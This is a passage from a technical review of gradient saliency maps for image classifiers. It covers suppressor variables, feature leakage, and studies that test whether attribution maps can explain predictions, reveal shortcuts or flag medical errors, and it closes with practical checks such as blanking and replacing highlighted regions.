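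The gradient of f is (1, −1), so the map is equally bright on both inputs. Other methods also give x₂ a nonzero score. If s = 1 and n = 2, then x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, and both gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline give scores of 3 and −2. Occlusion sets x₂ to zero, which changes the output from 1 to 3.

The suppressor can even be the brightest input in the saliency map. If x₂ is n/10 instead of n, the best rule becomes x₁ − 10x₂, and the gradient is ten times as large on x₂ as on x₁. Rick Wilming and other researchers proved a general version of this in 2023. According to Clark and colleagues, they used a two-variable linear example to show that many popular attribution methods can give suppressors arbitrarily high importance. Wilming's group also found that faithfulness tests, which score a map by how well it matches the model's behaviour, tend to reward highlighting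 suppressors. In the example above, deleting x₂ cuts accuracy from 100% to 69%, so a deletion test would reward a map for highlighting it.

Suppression and feature leakage can look the same on a saliency map but differ in other ways. The table compares the suppressor x₂ with an empty relevant coordinate in the ten-coordinate block data, where leakage occurs.

| | Suppressor x₂ | Empty relevant coordinate |
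|---|---|---|
| Information about the label by itself | None in any image | None in this image, but some in others |
| Gradient | As large as on x₁ | As large as on the signal |
| Effect of setting it to zero | Accuracy falls to 69% | None |
| Effect of adversarial training | Sensitivity should remain | Sensitivity disappears if the budget is large enough |

The last entry for the suppressor follows from arithmetic. An adversary who can change each input by up to ε can change x₁ − x₂ by at most 2ε, so the rule still classifies correctly when ε is below 0.5. Any other linear rule leaves some noise in its output and makes mistakes even without an attack. Adversarial training therefore does not favor a linear network that ignores x₂.

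Whether highlighting x₂ is an error depends on what the user wants to know. Clark and colleagues call it an error because they count a feature as important only if it has a statistical association with the label. That definition suits a doctor who wants to learn which parts of a scan indicate disease, but not an engineer who wants to know what could break the classifier, since corrupting x₂ would break it.

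Results on Clark and colleagues' images suggest that networks use suppressors when they can. With white noise in the background, where every pixel varies independently, a linear classifier reached 89.7% accuracy at a signal strength of 0.03. With smoothed noise, where neighbouring pixels vary together, it reached 100% at a weaker strength of 0.02, probably because it can use pixels just outside the figure to estimate and subtract the noise inside it.

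The maps got worse as the classifiers' task got easier. In most settings, attribution methods put less of their attribution on the figures when the noise was smooth. The drop was clearest when the figures moved and rotated, and in that setting a simple edge filter that ignores the network beat nearly all the methods. These comparisons focus on SHAP, LRP, Integrated Gradients and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's responses around one image. They are therefore better evidence about attribution methods in general than about the plain gradient.

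Suppression may also explain some of the attribution outside the altered regions in Zhou and colleagues' photographs. The surroundings don't indicate the label by themselves, but a network could use their brightness to judge whether the centre is artificially dim. Zhou and colleagues overlook this possibility when they assume that pixels outside the region cannot contribute to high accuracy. They don't test whether their networks make this comparison.

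Activation patterns are one remedy for suppression, but they would not fix leakage. An activation pattern replaces a model's weights with a measure of how each input varies together with the model's output. In the two-variable example, x₁ varies with the output and x₂ does not, so the pattern is (1, 0), which removes the suppressor. Clark and colleagues report that these patterns gave the best explanations in an earlier study of linear models by Wilming's group. But in the ten-coordinate block data, each of the five relevant coordinates holds the signal equally often. All five therefore vary with the output to the same degree, and the activation pattern is as leaky as the gradient.

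### Does the design explain the differences?

The table sets out the designs and what researchers found for the plain gradient.

| Dataset | Does the signal move? | Null region | Evidence that the model uses the signal | Plain-gradient result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlockMNIST | Between two blocks | Fixed patch | Accuracy and zeroing | Highlights both blocks |
| Kim and colleagues, simple tasks | Anywhere | Black, with irrelevant objects | Accuracy for every combination of objects | Less than half on the relevant object, better with robust training |
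| Rao and colleagues, ordinary grid | Between four cells | Other photographs | Confident classification of each photograph alone | Nearly as much outside the cell as inside |
| Rao and colleagues, disconnected grid | Each logit has a fixed cell | Other photographs | No connection to other cells | Nearly perfect |
| Yang and Kim, scene network | Scene surrounds a moving object | Pasted object | Accuracy without objects | Few false positives, but little contrast between networks |
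| Zhou and colleagues | Only within a set region | Rest of the photograph | Random relabelling | Not consistently within the region |

The results from the ordinary grids and the letter-and-box tasks agree best with BlockMNIST. In both, the signal can appear in many places and the network must respond to it in all of them, the condition under which leakage should occur. The effect of robust training in the letter-and-box tasks also supports the leakage explanation, because leakage should shrink when networks become robust. The disconnected grid removes that condition, and the gradient's errors disappear. But it also removes every other way one cell could affect another's logit, so the result doesn't show that leakage in particular caused the errors.

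Yang and Kim's favourable result is compatible with the BlockMNIST result because maps score well on their tests when they change little or not at all. Zhou and colleagues found attribution in places where no image has a signal, which points to a further problem. Suppression and ordinary gradient noise are both possible causes.

Yona and Greenfeld's result with paired photographs is still the hardest to reconcile with the others. Plain gradients highlighted only the relevant photograph, wherever it was. The only evidence for this is example maps, but no difference in the design clearly explains it. Computing the null-block score on their images would show whether the examples are typical.

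A fixed-position control would make the other comparisons more informative. Clark and colleagues tested both fixed and moving figures, and most methods did better on one of the fixed tasks than on the moving one. But the moving figures also rotate, have thinner strokes and need a different signal strength, and the scoring no longer counts empty places as correct. For the letter-and-box images, a simple control would keep the large box in the same place in every image. If the gradient then concentrated on the box, leakage would be the likely cause of its spread in the original images. If the gradient stayed spread out, noise would be the better explanation.

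## When can a gradient saliency map be relied on?

A gradient saliency map is reliable for measuring how a classifier's output responds to very small changes in an image. It can also help confirm a suspected visible shortcut, a clue that predicts the label in the training data but is unrelated to the task. It is weak evidence about why a network made a particular prediction, and there is no good evidence that doctors can use it to identify wrong predictions. Most tests from 2025 and 2026 examined related methods, such as Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad, so they provide only indirect evidence about the plain gradient.

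### Explaining one prediction

An online marketplace that rejects a customer's photograph as AI-generated may have to justify the decision. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) built a detector for such photographs and tested whether a saliency map could serve as evidence for its decisions. They compared 15 attribution methods, including SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients but not the plain gradient, with three control maps that don't depend on the detector: random noise, a blob in the centre, and the edges in the photograph.

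One test blurred regions in order of their scores and measured how far the detector's logit fell. On 200 photographs in which an AI tool had altered one region, 12 of the 15 methods beat the random map. On 60 fully generated images, eight did. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients beat the random map on both sets. Other tests measured how well each map located the altered region. The table gives some results for the 200 altered photographs. Average precision is high when a map ranks the altered pixels above the rest.

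| Map | Advantage over random map when blurring | Average precision | Peak inside altered region |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.128 | 0.197 | 30.0% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.119 | 0.180 | 17.0% |
| Occlusion | 0.176 | 0.256 | 60.5% |
| Ensemble of regional maps | 0.155 | 0.466 | 44.0% |
| Centre blob (control) | 0.037 | 0.462 | 56.0% |
| Edges (control) | 0.015 | 0.380 | 65.0% |
| Random (control) | 0 | 0.170 | 7.5% |

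Excluding one method that produced usable maps for only five photographs, no method clearly beat the best control on either measure of location. Four methods beat the best control on another measure, the share of a map's positive scores that fell inside the altered region. Occlusion scored highest at 0.287, compared with 0.252 for the edge map. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients scored below the edge map.

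So SmoothGrad found pixels that affect the detector's output, but most of them had not been altered. The maps may still reflect the detector accurately. It learned from fully generated images, whose traces cover the whole frame, and it missed 125 of the 200 alterations. When the detector calls an altered photograph real, an accurate map need not highlight the alteration. The reference regions are also imprecise. For one editing tool, a median of 34.5% of the changed area lay outside the requested region. A moderator who assumed the brightest area was the forged part would therefore often be wrong, even if the map was faithful to the detector.

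The blurring result is also uncertain. An earlier version of the detector classified 96 of 100 altered photographs as real, and no method beat the random map on that version. When Kuturin and colleagues replaced regions with the average colour instead of blurring them, the advantage of their regional methods became a disadvantage. They did not repeat this comparison on the final detector.

For the plain gradient, BlockMNIST is still more direct evidence, because its discriminative features are known. A bright region in a standard network's map is best treated as a guess about what matters to the prediction, which the user can test by changing that region and running the network again.

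### Confirming a suspected shortcut

Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, describes a small experiment in which the shortcut's location is known. One network was trained to distinguish cats from cars in CIFAR-10 photographs, with 300 training images per class. A second network was trained on the same task, but with a white 5-by-5-pixel square in the top left corner of every car image. The square covers 2.4% of the image, so a map's brightest pixel would rarely fall there by chance.

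| Network | Test images | Accuracy | Gradient map's peak in corner | Grad-CAM's peak in corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without marker | With marker | 83.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with marker | With marker | 98.0% | 96% | 100% |
| Trained with marker | Clean | 63.0% | 56% | 92% |

The network trained without the marker was 86.5% accurate on clean images. The other network's accuracy dropped from 98% to 63%, which shows that it relied on the marker. Both kinds of map highlighted the right corner when the marker was there.

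In the clean images, the corner holds only ordinary background. Birchfield counts Grad-CAM's 92% as successful detection and calls Grad-CAM the more trustworthy tool. That is reasonable for testing whether the network has learned the shortcut. But for finding which part of an image shows a cat or a car, the bright corner is feature leakage, and Grad-CAM does worse than the plain gradient.

Every car in training had a marker, so the network may have called a clean car a cat because the marker was missing. If so, highlighting the empty corner would be correct, unlike highlighting a null block in BlockMNIST. A better test would give both classes a marker in one of two corners at random, with its colour indicating the class. The empty corner would then carry no information about the label, so brightness there would be easier to interpret.

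The experiment comes from lecture notes written largely by an AI model, according to their preface. The notes report results for only one network of each kind and only for the brightest point of each map, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

### Can a map reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects?

In the marker experiment, the person checking the maps knew which corner to look at. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested the harder case where the checker doesn't know the spurious signal. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dog breeds, and added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images of one class. They counted a network as relying on the signal if adding it to other images switched more than 85% of the predictions to that class, and as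 normal if no signal switched more than 10%.

They compared maps using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. For the plain gradient and the hospital tag, the average similarities were:

| Maps compared | Hand | Knee | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relying network on a tagged image, and an ideal map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Normal network on a tagged image, and an ideal map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
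| Relying and normal networks, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

The plain gradient highlighted the tag almost as strongly when the network did not rely on it as when it did. On the dog photographs, the signal was stronger when the network did not rely on the tag. A bright tag is therefore poor evidence that a network uses the tag, unless the user also removes it and checks the output. All the methods did poorly on the blurred background, even in a test specifically for it.

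The last row represents a user who has never seen a tagged image. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal the shortcut in this case. The numbers alone do not settle this, because a similarity of 0.37 means the two networks' maps differ quite a lot. Two normal networks with different random starts might differ as much. Without that comparison, we cannot tell how much of the difference comes from the shortcut. In practice, a user also has only one network to look at.

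In a more practical test, a user study asked 200 participants to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. For a classifier that relied on a spurious signal, the median rating was 4 with no explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not participants knew about possible spurious signals. Only participants who knew about them and used TCAV, which measures a network's response to a user-defined concept, rejected the faulty classifier, with a median rating of 2. The study did not include plain gradients.

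*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts. More recent work mostly avoids inspecting one map at a time. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) compare three networks: the one being audited, a reference network trained on balanced data, and a network that predicts a suspected attribute, such as a patient's sex. They rank the regions of each image by average Grad-CAM score and take each region's median rank across the test set. They then measure how closely the audited network's ranking matches the attribute network's, controlling for the reference network's ranking.

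In one test, networks were trained to detect fluid around the lungs on 10,000 X-rays, only 50 of which broke the link between that condition and sex. The remaining correlation between the two rankings was 0.76 to 0.92, depending on the network and the choice of regions. It fell towards zero as the share of images that broke the link rose to 40%. Feature leakage should do less harm in an audit like this, because the aim is to find the places that matter across the dataset, not in one image. But the images must line up with one another, and the user must name the attribute in advance, so the method does not find unsuspected shortcuts.

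Shortcuts whose position varies between images are harder to find this way. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) combines saliency maps with image segmentations and reports finding shortcuts that barely affect accuracy. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) extends the three-network comparison by grouping recurring patterns, which may separate several shortcuts in one network. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) traces a prediction to regions of particular training images and reports that this exposes patch-based shortcuts that conventional attribution methods miss.

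Some shortcuts have no specific location in the image. Kuturin and colleagues' first detector of generated images scored 0.9999 out of 1 on held-out images, largely because the real photographs were WebP files and the generated ones were JPEGs. They discovered this because they distrusted the high score and converted the generated images to WebP, which lowered it to 0.7254. A saliency map would probably not have helped, since traces of compression cover the whole image.

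### Checking a medical classifier

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether heat maps can warn a doctor when a classifier is wrong. They used a convolutional network and a vision transformer, both trained on chest X-rays from one American hospital, and tested them on new X-rays from that hospital, from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks flagged were false positives.

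They measured how strongly the map concentrated on the chest for each flag, then tested whether this separated correct flags from wrong ones. They compared it with the network's confidence, defined as the distance between its score and the threshold for flagging. The table shows the results for the convolutional network and Grad-CAM. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Test images | Concentration on the chest | Confidence |
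|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

Confidence predicted errors better everywhere, though only modestly well. Combining confidence with the maps did not help, and in Hanoi it made error detection worse. At the training hospital, maps that concentrated on the chest were associated with slightly more errors, so the combined detector learned to treat that concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, such maps were associated with fewer errors. Chapagai and colleagues attribute much of this reversal to differences in which conditions the network flagged at each hospital.

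LIME and a gradient-based form of SHAP showed a similar shift for the convolutional network. The plain gradient was not tested, but the likely reason for the failure applies to it too. When a network mistakes a harmless shadow in the lung for disease, a faithful map should highlight that shadow. A faithful map can therefore look sensible even when the diagnosis is wrong.

A sensible-looking map is not necessarily faithful either. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) tested seven attribution methods on a vision transformer that classified breast MRI scans as having no lesion, a benign one or a malignant one. The plain gradient was again not among them. In one malignant scan, all the methods that explain a specific class highlighted the lesion, but they performed quite differently when the researchers removed patches in order of importance.

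The results also depended on how they removed a patch. They made it black, made it white, filled it with the scan's lowest intensity, or blocked it inside the transformer's attention layers so that it took no part in the computation. The table gives the network's average confidence over the whole removal process. A lower average is better, because removing important patches should reduce confidence quickly.

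| Ranking of patches | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Blocked attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

When patches were removed by turning them black, no method did much better than a random order, and HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, did slightly worse. When they were removed by blocking attention to them, all three methods did clearly better than random. The black value was darker than anything in the test scans, so blacking out any patch probably disturbed the network. A hospital that tested only with black patches could therefore reject a useful method. The study used 116 test scans and a network with 57% accuracy, so its ranking of methods may not hold elsewhere, but the fill had a large enough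 effect to take seriously.

Editing the scan tests a suspected shortcut more directly than a saliency map does. *RoentMod* (2025) does this with synthetic changes to chest X-rays, and notes that finding shortcuts with saliency maps requires experts to review large sets by hand.

### Measuring local sensitivity

The gradient is the right tool for finding which small changes to the input would alter a score. If each pixel can change by at most a tiny amount ε, the largest possible change in the score is approximately ε times the sum of the gradient magnitudes. Developers can therefore use the gradient to find where a classifier is vulnerable to slight noise. For a decision between two classes, they would use the gradient of the difference between the two logits.

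A larger change to a pixel that is dark in the saliency map can still affect the model's output. Sarpong and Commey describe a way to measure sensitivity over a larger range. If SmoothGrad averages signed gradients, it gives the exact gradient of a smoothed model, whose output is the original model's average output over noisy copies of the image. This no longer holds if it averages their magnitudes instead.

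The separate detectors from the ten-coordinate block data, which switch on at 0.5, show how much the range matters. At e₁, their plain gradient is 1 on coordinate 1 and 0 on coordinates 2 to 5. When Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 is added, an empty coordinate goes above 0.5 or below −0.5 about 32% of the time, so its average gradient is 0.32. Coordinate 1 stays above 0.5 about 84% of the time, so its average is 0.84. The smoothed map correctly shows that the network responds to larger changes in the empty coordinates, but it has become leaky as an explanation of this one prediction.

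### Checks a user can run

To check whether a training setup is prone to leakage, a user can build two small synthetic versions of the task, one where the object's position varies between images and one where it is fixed, like BlockMNIST and BlockMNIST-Top. If networks with the same architecture and training settings highlight the empty position only when the object's position varies, leakage is the likely cause. This test cannot prove that a bright region in the original network's map is leakage, or rule out leakage in that network, because it uses different networks trained on simpler data.

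Comparing the map with one that ignores the image takes less work. One such control is a blob at the centre of the image, whose location score shows how much of a good score comes from objects usually being in the middle. Another is the average saliency map over the whole dataset, which reflects what the network has learned but nothing specific to this image. In the ten-coordinate block data, the averaging network gives every image the same map, so its map could never beat the dataset average, while a map that picked out the signal would. Beating these controls does not prove that a map is faithful, and a faithful map may lose to them on location if the network uses something other than the object.

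Blanking the highlighted region and replacing it are two different tests, and a user should run both. Blanking shows whether the prediction needs what is there. Replacing it with evidence for another class, such as a different digit or a marker, shows whether the prediction could change if something else were there. The two results together are more informative than either alone:

| Effect of blanking | Effect of replacing | Likely explanation |
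|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | The network uses what is in the region |
| Small | Large | The region could hold evidence, but this image has little there |
| Small | Small | The brightness is noise, or other regions hold the same evidence |
| Large | Small | The network needs the original content, or the blank fill itself disturbs it |

These readings are provisional. The effects of two parts of a region can cancel, as with a suppressor variable, so it helps to blank smaller pieces too. It also helps to try several fills, change a random region of the same size for comparison, and record probabilities or logit differences as well as the predicted class. If the test involves retraining, the model can learn to predict the label from the shape of the removed area.

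Comparing maps across many images can reveal a location that stays bright whatever it contains, like the corner in the marker experiment. This suggests a fixed shortcut or leakage. Comparing the maps with those of a network trained without the suspected clue helps rule out a general tendency to highlight edges or borders. But averaging over images can hide a rare or moving shortcut, and even a consistently bright location may not have affected a particular prediction. Blanking and replacing are better checks for a single disputed prediction because they use the actual network and image.
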